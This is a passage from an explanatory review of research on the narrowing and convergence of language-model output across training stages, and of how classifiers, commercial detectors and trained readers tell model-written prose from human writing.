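Banning each model's 20 most frequent names removed more than three quarters of the repetition, lowering the average chance of a match to about 1.6%. Most of the remaining matches involved names that became frequent after the ban, such as Hemlock for Gemma. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this displacement.

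### Shared ideas and shared style

When asked to name any tree, 105 models nearly always named the oak, which shows that they share a preference about content. Possible causes include similar web data, similar post-training, and training on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Agreement about content doesn't show that the models write alike. Two models could both compare time to a river, one in a plain sentence and the other in an ornate paragraph. The census can't detect that difference because, as Parikh says, it doesn't measure tone or style. Wenger and Kenett chose tests that exclude style as far as possible, and Patel and colleagues leave stylistic measures to future work.

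Similarity scores for longer answers could reflect style as well as content, but Schaeffer and colleagues found little sign of this in the one direct check. When they compared answers to different queries, the similarity was 0.111 if the same model wrote both and 0.109 if different models did, so each model's own style added almost nothing to the score. They caution that style might matter more between answers on the same topic, where they couldn't separate it from content without human answers.

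Texts can also share a style without sharing ideas. The model-written essays that Su and colleagues studied varied almost as much in meaning as the human ones but much less in style. Dong and Yakura found a similar pattern in an experiment where people thought of their own metaphors and AI helped only with the explanations. The metaphors were about as varied as metaphors written without AI, but the metaphors and explanations together were more alike.

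The phrases that models from different companies repeat word for word are better evidence of a shared style, but Jiang and colleagues present them as examples and don't report how common they are. A fairer test would compare only answers that express the same idea, such as all the river metaphors, and measure whether grammar and word choice differ less between models than between people. Even if models do write more alike than people, each could still have its own habits that a classifier could recognise.

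## Which training stage narrows the output

Base models usually write more varied text than the assistants built from them, so at least some of the narrowing happens during post-training. Researchers disagree about which stage contributes most. In the most detailed comparison, the stage that contributed most depended on the examples developers used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Other experiments show that base models are already strongly biased toward certain answers and give them readily when a prompt sounds like an assistant.

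### A mistaken diagnosis

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When Janus asked "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave single tokens a probability above 99%. The replies from davinci varied widely. When Janus changed words in the middle of a reply and let text-davinci-002 continue from there, the model usually returned to much the same ending, once word for word.

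When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put much more probability on 97 than on other numbers, and its ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. A lower temperature can't explain that difference, because it widens the gaps between probabilities without changing their order. Raising text-davinci-002's temperature didn't restore the variety either. Its replies about bugs hardly changed at 1.4 and became nonsense at 1.9.

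The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus later learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction. Readers commenting on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explained that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-002 collapsed more than OpenAI's RLHF model, and that RLHF models sometimes gave more varied output than base models.

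RLHF could still have been involved. When a commenter asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, where the top-rated outputs came from, he said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied habits that RLHF created. So a habit that first appears in one model during SFT can still come from another model's preference tuning.

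### Three paths from one base model

OpenAI's secrecy made it hard to tell which training stage narrows the output, but some newer developers publish a model after every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, all trained from the same base model by one of three paths.

The Think path begins with SFT on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct path starts from the fine-tuned Think model and continues with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both paths then go through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero path skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

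Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks, including coding, summaries and stories. They measured semantic diversity, the mean distance between the embeddings of the 16 outputs. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
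| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct model started from the Think model, which had already lost 62%, and regained about two fifths of that during further SFT on broader data, leaving a loss of 38%. So SFT can widen a model's output as well as narrow it, which is to be expected because it has the same objective as pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning made output more varied when it was too uniform and less varied when it was too diverse.

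Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to take training examples from many models. That is sensible, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the Instruct examples also leave out the reasoning steps and include new kinds of task, and the Instruct model inherits whatever the Think model learned. The two paths ended only four percentage points apart, so the broader data mostly delayed the loss of variety.

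The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because training changed them so little, so their 93% is weaker evidence than it looks that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. In the Instruct path, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, though its average effect across all tasks was small. Sinha and colleagues' explanation of how one correct answer can crowd out another applies best when reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, as in Olmo.

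Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on only the correct outputs for six tasks with checkable answers. Less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one coding test, compared with 57% to 64% on the mathematics tests and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

Studies of other models place the loss of diversity at different stages. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a study by Liu found that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Parikh examined three post-training pipelines with the one-word census and found that SFT moved answers towards those of other models more than any other stage did, while later stages changed little. These results needn't conflict, since Karouzos and colleagues found that the main loss occurred at different stages even within one family of models. Parikh also measured agreement with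 other models, which can rise without any change in how much one model's answers vary.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on stories beginning "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories varied much less in meaning, and larger tuned models generally produced less variety than smaller ones. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, didn't close the gap.

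### Better stories, but fewer kinds

Stories have no correct answers to check, so Karouzos and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge their quality. It rated the final Think and Instruct models' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Over the same training, the Vendi score for 16 stories from one prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

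Someone who asks for one story is clearly better off with the assistant than with the base model. An assistant acting as judge may favour assistants' habits, but that preference alone is unlikely to produce a margin of 97 to 3. The reduced variety matters only when many people ask, or one person asks many times. Some of the base model's variety probably came from stories that strayed from the prompt, which readers would not miss.

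Karouzos and colleagues also counted distinct words and phrases, adjusting for length. On most tasks, this measure stayed level or rose as meaning narrowed. On stories, the Think path's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The researchers conclude that the assistants use varied wording to express nearly the same content.

The base model's very low score may simply be due to the sampling temperature. Every model was sampled at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, and base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. If some of its stories got stuck in loops, part of the apparent gain in vocabulary comes only from the looping having stopped.

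Su and colleagues found the reverse, that style narrowed while variety in meaning stayed almost the same, but each essay in their study answered a different question. Writing can also have a large vocabulary and a uniform style if it keeps using the same kinds of sentence.

### Favourites in the base model

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that post-training mostly brings out preferences a model acquired in pretraining. The researchers first gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 open-ended queries to two open model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of post-training. The mean similarity between a model's answers to the same query was already 0.71 to 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and 0.81 to 0.84 after the final stage.

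Fortier and colleagues call the later increases modest. That is fair for Olmo 3, but DPO raised the similarity between answers from 0.71 to 0.80 for the smaller Tülu model and from 0.73 to 0.82 for the larger one, which removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers. Tülu's scores before DPO were also close to the 0.70 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing different ideas. The comparison leaves out base models because they don't reliably answer questions, so it can't show how much SFT itself changed the output.

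Their next experiment tested what SFT can add. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples of instructions and answers, including 30 metaphors. None of these metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected to see. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. When fine-tuning had updated all of the model's weights, 57% of the metaphors for time used a river and 79% of those for nostalgia used a photograph. The model had learned the format from the examples, but these images must have come from somewhere else.

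Fortier and colleagues then repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic. One more example of time as a river raised the river's share from 57% to 90%. In another run, the extra example for time began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", and the other topics had food metaphors too. The model never used any of the foods. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify an existing preference but can't introduce a new one.

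Their own follow-up weakens that conclusion. The model learned the sandwich after seeing five to seven copies of it, which made up less than 1% of the training examples. Even single food examples reduced the river's share from 57% to 39% and the photograph's from 79% to 32%. The safer reading is that familiar images are much easier to teach than strange ones. Commercial training sets contain millions of examples, so a strange habit has many chances to recur often enough for a model to learn it.

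The most direct evidence comes from base models with no fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues had the Llama base model complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same prompt, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. With the same opening, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of completions, respectively.

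Time is an extreme case, as it was in the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind. Llama's most common images for the other four topics had shares of only 21% to 51%. The results also depended on the examples in the prompt. Llama used the river 82% of the time after three well-known metaphors, but only 27% of the time after three less conventional ones, when it also used 26 images other than the river and the thief.

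A good predictor should react like this, because conventional metaphors are likely in the kind of text that includes "Sure! Happy to help." How a base model acquires a particular favourite is less clear. Fortier and colleagues report that frequency in the pretraining text doesn't predict the favourites by itself, but they call this analysis preliminary and didn't examine the pretraining collections directly. General word frequency didn't explain the favourites in Parikh's census either, though a favourite may still be a common answer to the particular question asked.

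### Do the two studies conflict?

Karouzos and colleagues find that post-training removes about two thirds of a model's variety, while Fortier and colleagues say that the convergence exists before post-training. They can both be right, because the first study measured how much outputs vary across a wide range of tasks, and the second looked for a preferred answer under a prompt that imitates an assistant. A base model can strongly prefer one answer in chat-like text and still write varied prose elsewhere. Post-training makes the model behave as though every prompt came from a chat, so one of its many modes of writing becomes its default.

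Fortier and colleagues' results also show that post-training can change a model's favourite metaphor, not just reveal it. Given the assistant-style opening, Llama's base model most often compared language to a bridge and nostalgia to a time machine. After SFT, it preferred a map and a photograph. Olmo 3's base model most often compared time to a thief, but all six metaphors for time that they print from its later stages use a river. Six examples are few, and the prompts differed, but Janus saw a similar reordering in the random numbers. Pretraining seems to supply several strong candidates, and post-training influences which one the model favours.

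Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse fine-tuning data would help much with the narrowing, whereas Karouzos and colleagues recommend it. The Instruct model's partial recovery supports using more diverse data, but the Think and Instruct paths have similar end points, which suggests it might not help much. If the base model's diversity fell by about 62% when it was run on all 15 tasks with an assistant-style prompt, most of the loss at SFT would come from the change of context. Neither study ran this test, and their figures for Olmo 3 aren't directly comparable because they sampled at different temperatures.

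### The lighthouse stories

Another way to find the source of a habit is to trace it through the training data. Hamilton and Mimno did this for the words that dominate models' stories. The table shows how often four of these words occur per million words in the generated stories and in three other collections, two of which are training data for Olmo 3.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
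|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

Post-training is a plausible source of the names, because "Elara" is 90 times as common in the post-training fiction as in the pretraining fiction. It isn't a plausible source of the lighthouse and its keeper, because "lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training fiction and "keeper" is less common.

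Hamilton and Mimno also divided the post-training stories by stage and found at least one of their 11 characteristic words in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the reinforcement learning stories. The rising share suggests that preference tuning may narrow the output, but doesn't prove it. For DPO, they counted words only in the preferred answers. If the words were just as common in the rejected answers, DPO would not have trained the model to favour them. Nobody has yet retrained Olmo 3 without these 3,053 stories to see whether the name Elias disappears from its output.

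The names may also have come from other models. Hamilton and Mimno used a thinking version of Olmo, and according to Karouzos and colleagues, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT examples for Olmo's thinking path. If either model often used the name Elara, Olmo could have learned it by accurately imitating those examples.

### Words that raters like

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why language models overuse words like "delve". They had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The assistant used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words and the base model 4.3 times. The rates for "nuanced" were 51.4 and 0.6, but that ratio is unreliable because the base model used the word only about once in its entire output. Of the 814 words that the assistant used significantly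 more than the base model, 813 were also more common in the assistant's text than in the real abstracts.

To test whether raters' preferences could be responsible for the assistant's overuse of certain words, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and similar length. One abstract in each pair contained many of these words, and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of these words.

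That is a tiny preference, equivalent to a reward difference of about 0.1 in the standard model of such choices. But preference tuning with a low β can magnify it enormously.

"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, fits this explanation badly. People chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. They had suspected something similar about "delve" in an earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). Their later experiment left out texts with the most notorious AI words, so it doesn't test whether raters ever liked those words.

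Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT either. Juzek and Ward set SFT aside because nobody had linked it to overused words. Later studies found large changes at that stage, which makes it harder to dismiss.

### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest case of a habit with a known cause comes from OpenAI, which has access to its own training records. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Months later, the company noticed that the creatures were concentrated in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Those replies made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they used the word about 78 times as often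 as other responses.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions rose by almost the same proportion when it was off. Some of the model's outputs also ended up in later SFT data, which taught the habit again.

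This is a company's account of its own product, but the evidence is more specific than in the other cases because it identifies both the reward and the word. It also shows how a developer can accidentally create an offset.

### Is the style just that of explanatory prose?

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) concludes that post-training isn't the cause of assistants' style. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "in conclusion", in the output of 13 models, divided each feature's rate by its rate in a sample of pretraining text, and averaged the ratios. The difference between the base and instruction-tuned models wasn't statistically significant in any of four pairs.

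The numbers don't support such a firm conclusion. The average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, from 8 to 105, from 4 to 11 and from 3 to 7, and fell from 12 to 11 in the fourth. Features differ so much that even large changes can fail a significance test. A single feature can also dominate an average. Headers account for about 87 of the 105, because they hardly ever occur in the baseline text.

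Mahapatra's explanation deserves more attention than the test. All 15 prompts ask for explanatory essays, on topics such as remote work and renewable energy. Pretraining text includes every kind of writing, so even a perfect model of human text would use "in conclusion" more often in these essays than the web does as a whole. Mahapatra calls this context shift, and it probably accounts for part of the gap in any study that compares assistants with general web text. It can't account for the differences that Reinhart and colleagues found, because they compared each model's continuation of a text with the human continuation of the same text.

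Mahapatra also trained small models from scratch with an added reward for less certain predictions. The strongest version had an average ratio of 0.78, and Mahapatra describes it as closer to human style than commercial assistants. But its perplexity was 786, compared with 48 without the reward, so it was much worse at predicting text. An average near 1 can also hide overused and underused features that cancel each other out.

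### Training on other models' text

The top-rated samples used to train text-davinci-002, the outputs of Olmo 3's teachers and the outputs OpenAI reused are all training text written by models. Fortier and colleagues cite research in which models trained repeatedly on such text lost the rare parts of the original distribution. Chance alone can cause this loss. If one text in a thousand contains an unusual phrase, a sample of a thousand texts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained on that sample has no example to learn from.

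Sharpening speeds up the process. Suppose 60% of people write "autumn" and 40% write "fall", and each new model learns perfectly from the previous model's output at a temperature of 0.5. The share of "autumn" in the models' output grows to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Keeping human text in the training data limits this growth. If half of the data always comes from people, the share in the models' output levels off at 90%.

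Recursive training can also spread a style between companies. A model trained on the output of another company's assistant picks up some of the words and imagery that the assistant uses most, whichever stage first produced them. This may be one reason why models from different developers so often produce similar text, though no study has yet measured how much of the similarity it explains.

Text written by assistants also complicates the evidence from base models, because the web now contains a great deal of it and recent base models were trained on some of it. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may converge so easily because its pretraining data included more text resembling instructions and answers. When "Sure! Happy to help." prompts a base model to write about the river, the model may partly be imitating earlier assistants. Repeating the experiment on a base model trained only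 on text from before ChatGPT would help separate the influence of assistants from that of human writers.

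## What classifiers and trained readers can tell apart

The best detectors now almost always recognise prose that an assistant wrote from a plain prompt, and a trained classifier can usually identify which assistant wrote it. Some detectors look for unusually predictable text, and others for shifts in average word counts or common ways of organising a story. Their successes and failures therefore help show how model text differs from human text.

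### Unusually predictable text

The simplest detectors use a language model to calculate the average log-probability of a text's tokens, and flag the text if the average is high. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes one as a baseline, with Llama 3 8B as the scoring model. The method assumes that language models choose likelier words than people do. But some topics lead to predictable sentences whoever writes about them.

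DetectGPT, from 2023, tries to detect model-written text by comparing it with altered copies of itself. A second model makes the copies by replacing short stretches of the text, and DetectGPT measures how much the changes lower the text's probability. Text from a language model tends to be near a local peak in probability, where almost any change makes it less probable. Changes to human text usually lower its probability less.

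Binoculars, from 2024, uses two closely related models, such as Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. It calculates

score = average penalty for the text's actual tokens ÷ average penalty expected for tokens drawn from the other model's predictions

where the penalty is the negative log-probability, as in pretraining. If the actual penalty is 2.0 and the expected one is 2.5, the score is 0.8. A low score means that the writer kept choosing likelier words than the context called for, and Binoculars flags the text.

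All of these tests depend on sharpening, whether it comes from post-training or sampling settings. The plain GPT-2 samples that Holtzman and colleagues studied were less predictable than human writing, so a test for predictable text should miss them.

These tests do poorly on many recent assistants. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT by reducing each to its key points and then expanding those into a new abstract. Four public detectors, including Binoculars and a faster version of DetectGPT, missed more than two thirds of every model's rewrites when set to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. The rewrites may be harder to detect because they keep the original human content. They may also be harder to detect because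 newer assistants often use the unusual word pairs that Clark and colleagues found, which make a text less predictable.

### Shifts in word and grammar counts

Another approach is to count many features and let a classifier learn which ones differ between human and model text. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) counted short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. They gave the counts to a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. On four public collections, its F1 scores ranged from 94.7 to 98.7 out of 100, close to those of much larger neural networks. F1 combines the share of model texts that a classifier catches with the share of texts it labels as model-written that really are.

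The texts were about 300 to 500 words long, and none came from GPT-4 or anything newer. The classifier's performance did not change significantly on a new kind of writing, but it missed many more texts when they came from an unfamiliar model. It had therefore learned the habits of particular models rather than a general difference between human and machine writing.

McGovern and colleagues also found that chat models used parts of speech at rates slightly closer to those of humans than base models did, yet were easier to detect. A model can move closer to the human average on one group of features and still become easier to recognise, because of its other features or because its writing varies less.

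In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) used only 14 features and a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. They used it to distinguish about 5,000 human texts from 40,000 by eight open assistants, in five kinds of writing. Accuracy was above 90% in almost every test, but about 79% for GPT-OSS 120B.

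This is strong evidence of an offset from the human average, because a classifier that uses a weighted sum of features can barely detect a difference in spread. If a model matched the human average on every feature but had only 0.7 times the spread, and the features followed bell curves, the best such classifier would be right about 54% of the time.

The two most reliable features were lexical diversity, which measures how varied a text's vocabulary is, and entropy, which measures how evenly the text uses its words. The models' texts averaged about one human standard deviation higher than the human texts on entropy and two higher on lexical diversity, even though model texts often resemble one another. Length may exaggerate the gap in lexical diversity, because longer texts repeat more words. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, while the human texts included whole Wikipedia pages.

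Texts that a model had only edited were much harder to separate from human ones with these features, because editing raised lexical diversity slightly and lowered entropy.

### Learning from matched texts

Commercial detectors mostly use neural networks that learn their own features. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Pangram trains its network on human texts and closely matched model texts. A developer can make such a match, called a "mirror", by asking a model to write on the same subject as a human text, at the same length and in the same form. Matching the texts prevents the network from succeeding just by learning, for example, that model texts are more often about technology.

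The next step is negative mining. The developer runs the trained network on a large collection of human texts, finds the ones it wrongly flags as model-written, adds them and new mirrors of them to the training data, and trains again. This concentrates training on the human writing that looks most like a model's.

Pangram's recent versions use EditLens, which estimates how much of a text a model has changed instead of giving only a yes or no. Its training data include human texts that a model has edited to different degrees. Shan and colleagues found that neural detectors of this type were much better than the researchers' own 14 features at identifying whether a text had been edited at all, but the features were better at distinguishing edited text from fully generated text.

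GPTZero, another commercial detector, is harder to classify. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says it relies on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within the text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes the 2026 version as a neural network trained on human and model text.

### How accurate are commercial detectors?

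Detector companies advertise nearly perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98% accuracy on AI text for Pangram 3.0 and 99.76% average accuracy for GPTZero. Independent tests support such claims for ordinary assistant prose, but not for every model or task.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, they used about 2,000 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four models write similar ones. The Decoder reports that Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts as AI-written but performed poorly on very short ones. The open-source detector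 misclassified up to 78% of human texts, according to a BFI research brief of the same title (2025).

Epoch AI tested newer versions in 2026. It took 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It also gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro short prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". The table shows the results alongside those of Nakajima and Mizuno, who also tested Pangram on their scientific abstracts.

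| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Model texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero, May 2026 version | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |

Zero false positives in 495 passages is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author supplied five passages. The 5,000 abstracts give a tighter limit of about 0.1% for Pangram, but only for one journal.

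The same version of Pangram missed none of Epoch AI's model texts but up to four fifths of the rewritten abstracts. The tasks were very different, since the models in Epoch AI's test generated their own content, while those in the other study reworked a scientist's findings in at most 250 words. The choice of model also mattered, as Pangram missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites.

Testing a detector on old published articles could make its false positive rate look too low, because the developer may have trained it on the same articles, labelled as human. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, raises this possibility for old articles from the Pan African Review. University application essays are a better test because applicants rarely publish them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT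 and found very low false positive rates for the "AI" label. Memorised training texts are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low rates.

Both detectors can also label a text "mixed". When the study counted mixed and low-confidence results as AI, GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

Good detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed. Nobody knows who really wrote those articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right. Anand and colleagues, who knew the sources of their texts, ranked Pangram first of seven detectors, with a score of 0.982, and GPTZero second, with 0.909. The ranking stayed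 the same when they controlled for length.

### Plots and outlines

Models also make recognisable choices about what happens in a story. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 published short stories and had a model infer a writing prompt from each. Five assistants then wrote stories from those prompts. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the narrator explains the theme.

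To exclude style, one classifier was trained on only the 257 questions about narrative. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for human and model stories, was 93.2. Binoculars scored 55.9 on the full texts, not far above the score of about 45 that a detector would get by labeling every story AI. Classifiers trained on the wording scored above 99.

The narrator explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human stories, and 79% of AI stories had no subplot, compared with 57% of human stories. Human stories jumped around in time more and had more morally ambiguous protagonists. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words, so each gave the classifier a lot of evidence.

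*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) applied the method to company blogs, comparing 2,250 posts from before ChatGPT with 11,250 that five assistants wrote from matching briefs. A classifier using 176 structural features and no stylistic ones reached a macro-F1 of 97.0 on companies it had not seen in training. When each assistant reworded its own posts, the score fell only to 96.1. The typical AI post states its thesis and outline at the start, contrasts a modern approach with an outdated one, and restates the thesis at the end.

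Despite a macro-F1 of 97, the classifier wrongly labelled 20 of the 290 human posts as AI, or about 7%. It misclassified only nine AI posts. The study is good evidence that human and AI posts differ in structure, but this classifier would be a poor way to police individual writers.

Both studies also measured how unusual each text's structure was, using its distance from the 25 most similar texts. This measure alone separated human from AI texts with an AUROC of 0.898 for blogs and 0.73 for stories. That fits the idea that model text is too close to the common pattern. But there were five AI texts for every human one, all from the same brief, so AI texts had more close neighbours to begin with.

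StoryScope's other measure of spread avoids that problem. On average, human stories were 22% farther from the human centroid than AI stories were from their own model's centroid. The human stories had many authors, which probably explains part of the difference.

A language model chose and scored the features in both studies, so its biases could influence the results. On small samples, human judgments agreed well with the scores. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) examines another possible problem, which is that the prompt may determine some of the story features that the models seem to share.

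### Experienced readers

People can learn to recognise assistants' prose too. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge 300 nonfiction articles, each under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and assistants wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing labeled 57% of the AI articles in the first batch as AI-written, along with 52% of the human ones. This was hardly better than chance, though they were confident in their answers. Five people who often used the models for writing or editing flagged about 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five missed one AI article and was right about the rest of the 300 articles.

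The table shows the percentage of AI articles detected in the three batches that nobody had tried to disguise. Each batch had 30 AI articles. Fast-DetectGPT is the faster version of DetectGPT.

| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five experienced readers | 100 | 100 | 96.7 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 96.7 | 76.7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
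| Binoculars | 100 | 93.3 | 73.3 |

Individual readers were less reliable than the vote. One of the five recognised only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI reasoning model. In the batch that mixed human articles with Claude's, another reader wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones as AI-written. That reader relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and didn't know which words Claude overused.

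The readers most often cited words such as "crucial" and "vibrant" as signs of AI, followed by formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic endings and a lack of originality. They also noticed that journalists repeat "says", while assistants tend to use "notes" or "explains". Less experienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The skill seems to consist largely of knowing which words and patterns assistants overuse.

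The researchers found their first expert by chance and then recruited four people with a similar background, so the study shows what some experienced readers can do but doesn't measure how well regular users perform in general.

### Telling one model from another

A classifier can tell assistants' writing apart, which would be impossible if they all wrote the average of roughly the same web text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers themselves identified the right model only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU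 Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

To find out what the classifier was using, Sun and colleagues changed the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the layout, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
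| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Classifiers can tell which model wrote most answers even after the words are shuffled. Shuffling destroys the grammar, so word choice alone is enough to identify them. Classifiers still work on answers translated into Chinese, which replaces every English word, so the models must also differ in what they include, how much detail they give and how they organise it. Summaries remove many of these differences, and accuracy falls sharply.

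In a simpler test, a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and two-word phrases reached 85.5%. That result can't easily be explained if the models share the same average and differ only in spread, so their averages must differ.

Sun and colleagues also have evidence against the idea that models differ in style because each writes like the average of its own company's training data. They fine-tuned the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. They could then tell the two apart 59.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 96.5% before this shared training. When they instead fine-tuned two copies of one base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma, they could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Post-training data can therefore largely replace the style a model acquired in pretraining.

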